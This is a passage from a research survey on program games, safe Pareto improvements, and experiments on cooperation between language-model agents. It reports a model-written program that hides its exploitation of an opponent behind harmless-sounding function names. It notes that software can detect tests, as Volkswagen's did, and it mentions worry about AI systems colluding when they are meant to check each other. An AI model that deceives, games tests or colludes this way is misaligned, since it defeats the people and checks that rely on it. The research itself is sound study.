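Principals who haven't consulted each other may choose different designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that ϵGroundedFairBot and the proof-based program cooperate with each other. Because ϵGroundedFairBot copies its opponent's move, playing against it is much like playing against a copy of oneself. The program that cooperates only with exact copies defects against both.

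Stricter conditions for cooperation can make programs less compatible. The proof-based program cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 4 by defecting. PrudentBot, which Bárász and colleagues also proposed, defects against such opponents. It cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. ϵGroundedFairBot can't meet this condition, because it cooperates with any program at least occasionally. Oesterheld therefore analysed a version of PrudentBot that requires only a high probability of defection. With a threshold of 95%, it cooperates with an ϵGroundedFairBot whose ϵ is 1%. With a threshold of 99.5%, it defects, and ϵGroundedFairBot then defects 99% of the time.

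These results are encouraging, but they cover one simple game in which mutual cooperation is the obvious goal. Programs that bargain over a price could read each other's code perfectly and still demand different prices.

### Three or more players

ϵGroundedFairBot runs into trouble when there are three players, because each program then has two others to simulate. With ϵ at 1%, each simulation would start 1.98 new ones on average, so the process might never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. If A sees B defect, A can't tell whether B started it or was punishing C, so it may punish the wrong player.

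Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ϵ. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs with shortened versions of the list. The simulated programs have lower counts, so the process has to end. The simulations also give each program a history of imaginary earlier rounds, which shows who defected first.

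With a shared list of random numbers, this method can sustain any outcome the players could reach together that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain all the outcomes covered by Tennenholtz's result. Rivals who wanted the full range would therefore need a source of random numbers that they all trusted.

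### Language models that write the programs

Researchers wrote all these programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could write such programs too. They first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and strategy names, and 84% after they scrambled nearly all the other names too. This task was easier than a program game, where the opponent's behaviour can depend on one's own code. The strategies also came from a public library, so the models may have seen discussions of them in training.

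In the main experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both players. In each of ten matches, the two programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The programs could read each other's code as they played. Between matches, the model was given the results and the opponent's code, and wrote a new program for the next match. Some players had instructions only to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others could use deception where it helped.

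Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner compared average scores and did not give overall rates of cooperation or exploitation. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative players. The self-interested and deceptive players moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but deceptive players did not score much better than their opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in the code. By its classification, deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often, while cooperative players relied mainly on defensive measures.

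The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat. These can sustain cooperation without reading code, so the results are weak evidence on whether reading code helps. A game with only one round would have been a better test.

The researchers also simulated populations in which the types with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, self-interested players always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could end up entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive, depending on its initial mix of types.

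In a smaller experiment that came closer to the original idea, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, a looser test than requiring an exact copy. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, pairs of separately written programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Once both had cooperated in a round, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. However, the instructions suggested cooperating at first and using a strategy such as tit for tat when the code was hard to judge. The 85.5% therefore doesn't show how much comparing code contributed, or how these programs would do against an opponent that tried to exploit them.

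### Why neural networks are hard to read

Kimi-K2 wrote ordinary code, but many AI representatives will make their decisions inside a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why one network can't usefully take another's numbers as input. The first network would have to grow to handle the second, which would then have to grow to handle the first. Networks that behave alike can also have very different numbers, because rearranging a network's internal units reorders its numbers without changing what it does.

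Lin and colleagues propose that representatives write their strategies as ordinary code and use language models to interpret each other's code. A model reads the other side's code, writes code in response, and revises it using error messages and scores. The other side then does the same. Pairs using o4-mini quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games. In one of these, both sides got 11 if they chose the first option, but lost 30 if one chose the first and the other the second. In a more complicated game about gathering food together, their performance remained unstable.

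The two sides had no conflicting interests in any of these games, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. The method also searches for the best reply to fixed code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to code that does not depend on the opponent's program is to defect, so the method would not produce cooperation by itself.

Principals could also exchange the written instructions they give their language models. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating such prompts as the programs in a program game. People can read a prompt easily, but it determines what the model will do less precisely than code would.

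### Seeing only part of a program

In practice, a representative may know only how its opponent did on some tests, or which company developed it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. The program cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with is at least a required level, which they call the program's caution. They measure transparency on a scale from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it faces.

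They applied the model to a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight available programs. With full transparency, every population they simulated ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With partial transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When caution was 80% and the information concerned the opponent's behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Cooperation required a transparency of only 0.14 when caution was 50%, and full transparency when caution was 100%.

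The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an unproved assumption about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems colluding when they are supposed to check each other, so they see a low threshold as a danger.

### The code shown may not be the code that runs

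Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that applies to principals who want to show good faith. If each principal can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the equilibria in which each principal picks a single program have the same outcomes as those of the original game without programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection.

A principal who publishes a cooperative program and secretly runs another is in this position. Publishing code therefore helps only if the other side can check that the same code will run. A program game guarantees this by running the programs that the principals submit. Real principals might use a trusted third party, a smart contract or secure hardware. Testing the program would not be enough if it could detect the tests, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

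Even code that does run can be misleading. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive player planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and exploit it. It also planned to hide this behind a decoy function and comments about a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program left out the decoy but made the predictions in functions with harmless-sounding names. A careful reader could still have worked out what it did. In the earlier reading test, scrambling the names lowered o4-mini's score by only about four percentage points, which suggests that good models don't depend much on names.

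### What open code gives away

Publishing a program's code can also reveal its principal's secrets. If the rice buyer's code contains its limit of $2.00, the seller's program can read it and ask for $1.99. Leaving the number out of the published code doesn't help if the seller can run the buyer's program repeatedly to find the highest price it accepts. Storing the limit in a private file would prevent this, but it would also make the buyer's program harder for the seller to predict, and the code was published to make it predictable.

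Open code can also protect the buyer. The buyer's program could refuse any price above $1.50, and the seller could see that the refusal was binding. That might be enough for a single sale, but a company that buys from thousands of suppliers may not want all of them to know its limits. The theorems on program games offer little guidance here, because they assume that everyone knows the payoffs.

Principals could reveal less, such as only a score for how similar their representatives are. This would protect more of their secrets, but it would support cooperation only if secretly changing a representative from cooperating to defecting also changed the score.

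## Instructions that make a failed bargain less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the AI representatives' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the representatives would have bargained under the original instructions. The representatives still do the bargaining. Principals who fear that their representatives will insist on different prices could try to settle the price beforehand, but they would then have the same dispute themselves.

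### The demand game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with an example. Geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission, which acts as its representative. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army or only the country's leader. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

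| | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland refrains, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland demands, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is better whatever the other side does. That leaves the four cells in the upper left, which resemble the game of Chicken, with war in place of the crash. Each side loses 3 in a war.

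The parliaments cannot predict how their commissions will resolve this, but they can jointly give new instructions. Each commission may now choose only between the two options without an army. It must also treat the outcome where both leaders demand the desert as worth −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country. A parliament could arrange this by paying its commission according to the altered numbers.

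The table matches each outcome of the original game with its counterpart under the new instructions.

| Choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, but the options have different names. If they play equivalent games the same way, they will demand the desert without armies exactly when they would have demanded it with armies. A harmless standoff then replaces war, which leaves each country 4 points better off, and every other result stays the same.

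The gain depends on how often the commissions would have fought. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country averages 0.75. With the new instructions, each averages 1. Even without this calculation, the parliaments can know that neither of them will be worse off with the new instructions.

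### Whether representatives play equivalent games alike

The argument assumes that the representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such actions from the game doesn't change how they play the rest. It also assumes that they play isomorphic games in matching ways. Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by renaming the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

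Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions weak, and both are standard in game theory. The first becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments of their own or will play the game repeatedly. The second ignores context, but people often coordinate on an option because its name or history makes it stand out.

This could be a serious problem for language models, since small changes in the description of a crisis can change what they do. A model might demand the desert more readily when it is sending a leader than when it is sending an army, even if the payoffs in its instructions are identical. Developers could at least test for this by describing the same game to a representative in different ways.

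*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play. This principal also has to compare games without knowing which equilibrium the agents would reach in each.

### What the principals can leave open

An obvious alternative is a treaty under which both countries refrain and get 1 each. But if Aliceland's parliament expects Bobbesia to back down, it expects to get 2, so the treaty would leave it a point worse off. Bobbesia's parliament may be just as confident. Even a parliament with modest expectations has a reason to claim high ones, because doing so might get it a better treaty.

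The new instructions avoid this argument. Each country keeps whatever its commission would have won, so the parliaments don't have to agree on who would have prevailed or what division would be fair. But any unfairness remains too, so if Bobbesia would have backed down and got nothing, it still gets nothing.

Each parliament does need to verify both the goals and the permitted actions that the other gives its commission. If Aliceland alone gave up its army, Bobbesia could invade, gaining 5 while Aliceland lost 5. Bobbesia could also cheat while keeping its army at home, by telling its commission to treat a standoff as worth 1. The commission would then get 1 or 2 from demanding but only 0 or 1 from refraining, so it would always demand. Aliceland's commission, still treating a standoff as −3, would do best to give way.

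A program game can provide this assurance. Each country submits a program that plays the new game if the other program is the same, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A country that submits anything else can then get at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium of such a program game if ordinary play would give each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. A contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed would also provide this assurance.

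Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal from it, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both down. They also disagree about which of two projects to work on. Robot 1's owner can bind it not to steal, which makes guarding unnecessary. The owner also changes Robot 1's payoffs so that the dispute over projects has the same structure as before. Each possible result is then at least one point better for both sides. The owner could instead bind Robot 1 to the owner's favourite project, but the other side might retaliate against a commitment it considered unfair.

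### Renegotiating after a failed bargain

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principals can't or won't put probabilities on what their representatives will do. Many principals do assign such probabilities, and may be too confident in them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask whether principals like these would also accept safe Pareto improvements. They treat the principals as expected-utility maximisers, who choose whatever has the highest average payoff given their own probabilities.

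In the main example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. A meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

The assistants can fail even though they read each other's programs. Suppose each principal thinks the other's program will probably insist on its own favourite slot, but give way to a program that never yields. The best reply is to submit a program that never yields, so both principals do, and they don't meet. Both chose well given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong.

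DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation procedure to whatever program a principal would otherwise have submitted, which they call the default. The new program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, it finds the replacement that its own rule proposes, which must leave neither side worse off.
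4. If the other program proposes the same replacement, both carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

If both rules replace a clash with slot 3, each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

Adding this procedure can't lower a principal's expected payoff, provided that no opponent treats a program worse for being able to renegotiate. If the other program can't renegotiate, or makes a different proposal, the result is the same as it would be without the procedure. If the two proposals match, the principal does at least as well. This is true against every program the principal might face, so the conclusion holds whatever probabilities it assigns to them. To conclude that principals will add the procedure, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a principal adds it when doing so makes no difference to its expected payoff.

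### The Pareto meet minimum

The dispute can come back in step 3 if the first assistant proposes slot 1 as the replacement and the second proposes slot 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already recognised this difficulty, which researchers call the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program specifies a set of replacements that it would accept, and if the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. They show that each side can safely make its set large enough to guarantee both sides at least the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff each side gets anywhere on the Pareto frontier. In the scheduling game, the frontier consists of slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Each principal's lowest payoff on it is 1, the same as in slot 3.

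Suppose that, after a clash, the first assistant will accept any outcome that gives the other principal exactly 1 and its own principal at least 1. The second assistant does the same in reverse. The only outcome both will accept gives each principal 1, so they settle on slot 3. The first assistant's offer gives the second principal no more than it would have got from slot 1, so the second assistant has no reason to stop accepting slot 1.

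A lottery between slots 1 and 2 would be better, because it is worth 2 to each principal on average. But offering it is risky, because if the second assistant would have accepted slot 1, it might now hold out for the lottery. So the guarantee goes no further than the Pareto meet minimum. More rounds of renegotiation don't raise it, even if each round has to make both sides better off. Each side may think the other is about to concede almost everything, and so make only tiny concessions itself.

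The offer must also depend on the other side's program. An assistant that always accepted slot 3 could end up with that slot when it could have got the other side to agree to something better for itself. It should therefore add the minimum only where this can't displace a better result.

This guarantee helps much more in some games than in others. In the rice sale, a price of $2.00 is on the frontier but leaves the buyer no better off than no sale, and a price of $1.00 does the same to the seller. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore no better than failure, and the guarantee adds nothing. The guarantee is more useful where failure is worse than giving in completely. For example, if the two countries can choose only the options with armies, the minimum is 0 for each, compared with −3 for war.

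### Whether a softer failure leads to harder bargaining

Bargainers compromise partly because they fear failure. If a principal makes failure less painful, the other side may therefore demand more.

The demand game shows that this worry is well founded. Suppose the two countries keep their armies but agree to replace any war with a settlement worth 0 to each, and both commissions know it. If the other commission demands the desert, a commission now gets 0 whether it demands or refrains. If the other refrains, it gets 2 by demanding and 1 by refraining. Demanding is never worse and sometimes better, so both can be expected to demand. Each country then gets 0, which is worse than the 0.75 it would have averaged without the agreement, in the equilibrium where each commission demands a quarter of the time.

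Oesterheld and Conitzer's instructions avoid this because the commissions still treat a standoff as −3, so they have no new reason to demand the desert. But the parliaments know that a standoff is really harmless, so each would gain by appointing a commission that always demands, which would bring its country 1 or 2 instead of 0 or 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule this out by assuming that the representatives' way of playing is fixed. In practice, principals would probably have to fix their choice of representative before they discussed the new instructions, and prove that they had not changed it since.

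DiGiovanni and colleagues raise the worry about lost bargaining power themselves. Their answer assumes that opponents won't punish renegotiation. For the version with sets, they assume that if one side adds the outcomes that guarantee the minimum, the other side will respond only by accepting some of those outcomes too. This is plausible for an opponent that has already chosen its default, since the added outcomes give it nothing it couldn't get by giving in.

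The assumption is less convincing when principals are still choosing their defaults. The settlement worth 0 in the last example was the Pareto meet minimum, and it still turned demanding into the safer choice. The proof holds each principal's beliefs about the other fixed and shows that renegotiating is then at least as good as not renegotiating. It does not show that principals do better than they would if renegotiation were impossible, because the option to renegotiate could change what they believe and demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which realistic conditions would violate their assumptions.

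### Promises that others can check afterwards

Another answer to the objection is to keep the real consequences of failure bad in proportion to those of other outcomes. This also makes cheating easier to detect, because outsiders can see whether a country has sent an army but not whether its commission privately scores a standoff as −3.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies three types of commitment. In each, others can tell from watching the game if a player breaks the commitment. One type is disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions. Another uses a token game, in which each player secretly writes down a symbolic move and they all reveal their moves together. The moves mean nothing in themselves, but the players have promised in advance what they will really do after each combination.

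Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so it would never normally concede. The token game uses this option to improve every result:

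| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1's token is "dare" and player 2's is "swerve", player 2 actually concedes and player 1 pays 3 to player 2, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both tokens are "dare", the players draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. Each then gets −2 on average.

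Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the trade-off between daring and swerving is unchanged. In each game's symmetric equilibrium, each player dares one time in six. These are the players' true payoffs, so a principal has no more reason than before to send a stubborn representative.

But such promises can't improve the demand game. Its three peaceful results are already on the Pareto frontier, so any change to them would make at least one country worse off. With 2 and 0 fixed for each country, war must stay at −3 to keep all the payoffs in proportion.

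Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) get round this by bringing in an outsider. In the demand game, the countries could write down "demand" or "refrain" as tokens, but always refrain in reality and get 1 each. They then pay each other whatever the tokens require. If both tokens say "demand", each country loses 4 and ends up with −3, as in the original game, and the 8 points go to an outsider who has bought the right to them. A buyer who puts the chance of this at one in 16 would pay up to 0.5, which the countries split on top of what they would have got in the original game.

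This is like insurance in reverse, because the countries receive money now and pay out if they clash. It works in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. But the buyer profits when bargaining fails, so it must be unable to influence the players. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, and the price must stay hidden until they have played, since it might reveal what the buyer expects.

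### How often such improvements exist

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Each payoff was a random number between 0 and 1. They looked for the improvement that most increased the two players' combined payoff, assuming that all outcomes left after removing dominated actions were equally likely.

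| Method | Games with an improvement | Average gain in combined payoff | Games where only one side can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goals for representatives, as in the 2021 paper | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 1.0% |
| Token game in which players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 0.049 | 2.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 33.0% |

The original method found improvements slightly less often than a much simpler one, in which the players agree on a single result that is at least as good for both as anything they might otherwise reach. Such an agreement was possible in 7.5% of games. The original method needs a set of unused actions that mirrors the real dispute and is better for both sides, like the options without armies in the demand game. Random games seldom contain such a set.

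These percentages are weak evidence of how often real disputes allow such improvements, because real payoffs aren't random. Countries and companies often have a less destructive way to pursue the same dispute, which would favour the original method. The comparison is better evidence that payments help, because payments made token games more widely applicable and more valuable.

Payments also make it harder to agree on which improvement to use. When the original method worked, both players had the same favourite improvement in about 97% of cases. With token games and payments, this was true in only about 11%. In another 71%, only one player could gain, so the other had no reason of its own to take part. In the remaining 18%, both could gain but preferred different improvements, which gave them something new to bargain over.

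## CoopEval: four ways to make language models cooperate

Much of the theory of program games and safe Pareto improvements assumes rational players, but language models may not respond to incentives as rational players would. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with four better-known cooperation mechanisms: repeating the game, showing players each other's records, letting a mediator act for them, and letting them sign contracts. These mechanisms are meant to make cooperation more rewarding while leaving players free to defect. With contracts, the models achieved about 80% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with less than a third when they were shown each other's records.

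### Four games and six models

The six models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its older GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned step by step before answering and one that answered immediately. The models played in every combination, including against copies of themselves, and made more than 50,000 decisions. They were told to maximise their own points.

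They played four social dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise both get the lower price, plus 2 for the seller who chose it and minus 2 for the other.
- In the public goods game, three players each have 1 point to keep or put into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three split it equally, whether or not they contributed.
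- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business, while the owner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the investor invests and the owner shares. If the investor invests and the owner keeps everything, the owner gets 20 and the investor 0. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

### Defection without a mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues put all four games on one scale, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Without a mechanism, the models averaged 7%. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often cooperated. It did so about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

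Defecting is the right choice for a player that plays once and wants only points for itself, so the result shows that the newer models followed their instructions well. It is weak evidence of what they would do for a principal who also cared about the other side.

### Whether stronger models cooperate less

Earlier experiments suggested that reasoning makes models more selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers, with and without reasoning. Each model played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

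| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

The gap between models with and without reasoning was very large for OpenAI's and Google's models, but Claude's behaviour barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 defected even without reasoning. Some of these pairs also differ in other parts of their training, so a test on GPT-4o alone is more informative about the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of single-round public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% after working through 15 reasoning steps. It wrote those steps itself, and in one shorter trial the last step was to ensure its self-interest, so the content of the steps may explain part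 of the drop.

Groups of reasoning models also did worse. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. A principal who compared the two models' earnings in a mixed group would therefore choose o1, even though it lowers the group's earnings.

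*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a repeated public goods game with seven players. Four models without special reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, while OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned harder: 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. DeepSeek-V3, which almost always defected in Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, contributed 14.3 tokens here. The fact that this game was repeated may explain some of that difference.

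*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed any temptation to defect. Ten copies of a model had to exchange pieces of information to finish their tasks. Sending information cost nothing, and the instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. Across eight models, general capability barely correlated with the group's results (0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the best possible result, o3-mini 50% and the stronger o3 only 17%. When a program answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the task. Its low score came mostly from withholding or delaying information. A small bonus for sending information helped models that failed in this way.

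The evidence does not support a general rule that stronger models cooperate less. Reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in several models from 2024 and early 2025, but in CoopEval newer models defected whether or not they reasoned. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced.

### How each mechanism changes the incentives

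In CoopEval's repeated games, there was an 80% chance of another round with the same partner, and players could see the last three rounds. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of permanent defection (grim trigger) is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see what a new partner had done in its last three rounds. New partners might then defect against a player that had defected before. In a fuller version, players could also see the records of the partner's earlier partners. In theory, the extra records help because they show whether a past defection was selfish or punished another defector.

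A mediator acts for any player that delegates its decision, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player that delegates alone. If player B delegates, player A gets a payoff of 2 by also delegating, 1 by defecting itself and 0 by cooperating itself. If B does not delegate, delegating gives A the same payoff as defecting. So A never does worse by delegating than by choosing for itself.

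A contract sets payments between players that depend on their actions. Suppose a contract makes a defector pay the other player 2 points. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If A alone defects, its 3 points fall to 1 and B's 0 points rise to 2. If both defect, the fines cancel out. Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Without the contract, a player gains 1 point by defecting, so any fine above 1 point would make cooperation the better choice. The contract takes effect only if both players sign it. If one refuses, both can expect 1 point instead of 2, so each has a reason to sign.

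Each model had to design a mediator or contract. The models then voted for the designs they approved of, and each decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. However, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the mediator or rejects the contract, and defects.

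### Contracts and mediators did best

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over all the combinations of models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
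| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts raised the average payoff from 1.10 to 1.84 points. Their biggest advantage was in the three-player public goods game, where a contract can fine the free-rider alone. Punishing a free-rider by withholding one's own contribution also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong.

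Mediators did less well in that game partly because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often designed them badly. GPT-4o and Qwen also did not consistently delegate, even when delegating was in their interest. The models accepted winning contracts more readily, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

GPT-4o was the most generous model when there was no mechanism, but it had the lowest average payoff with repetition, mediators and contracts. With a mediator, it got 24% of the possible gain, compared with 85–87% for Claude and the two Gemini versions. It sometimes worked out that one action was best and then chose at random anyway, to remain unpredictable. The two Gemini versions did best overall and about equally well, so step-by-step reasoning made little difference to them.

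Contracts did not benefit every player equally. Because they move points between players, a model can end up with more than full cooperation would have given it, and a contract that raises the total payoff isn't necessarily a Pareto improvement. The Gemini version without reasoning averaged 114% with contracts, while Claude averaged 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes too nice and lost points against models that defected. The 0.85 average is very uncertain because each combination of models played only three times.

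### Why reputation did badly

The models did not use each other's records the way the theory requires. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet. Showing them more of the past did not help. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, even though a player then has less reason to protect its reputation. They were probably not weighing the long-term value of a good record.

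Reputation worked very well in the Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium. Models that saw only their partner's record averaged 4.96 points, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism and 4.33 with contracts. Reputation seems to work less well when a player can gain by cheating a partner it may never meet again. Representatives that deal with many strangers are often in this position. A marketplace could make records easier to use by labelling each participant as reliable or unreliable, but Tewolde and colleagues did not test this.

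### When principals switch to more successful models

Principals may replace a representative that does badly. Tewolde and colleagues modelled this with replicator dynamics, a calculation in which models with above-average payoffs become more common. They started with equal shares of the six models. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 7% to 2% of the possible gain, because the more cooperative models died out. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average payoff rose to 99–100%. They could not do this calculation for reputation.

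This is encouraging, because a mechanism that works only on generous models would fail as selfish ones spread. But the calculation reused payoffs from games the models had already played, and no model learned anything new. A developer that trained a model to exploit these mechanisms might get a different result.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found the opposite trend in larger groups. Three smaller models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote strategies as code, with instructions to favour either themselves or the group. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more. When users played in groups of 64, mostly selfish strategies took over and left everyone with low payoffs.

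These games lasted 20 rounds, but players saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a free-rider. Large groups also make free-riding more tempting. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, a player that contributed 1 point got half a point back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. CoopEval's repeated games had two or three players, so its 99% result probably does not apply to large anonymous groups.

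### Where mediators come from

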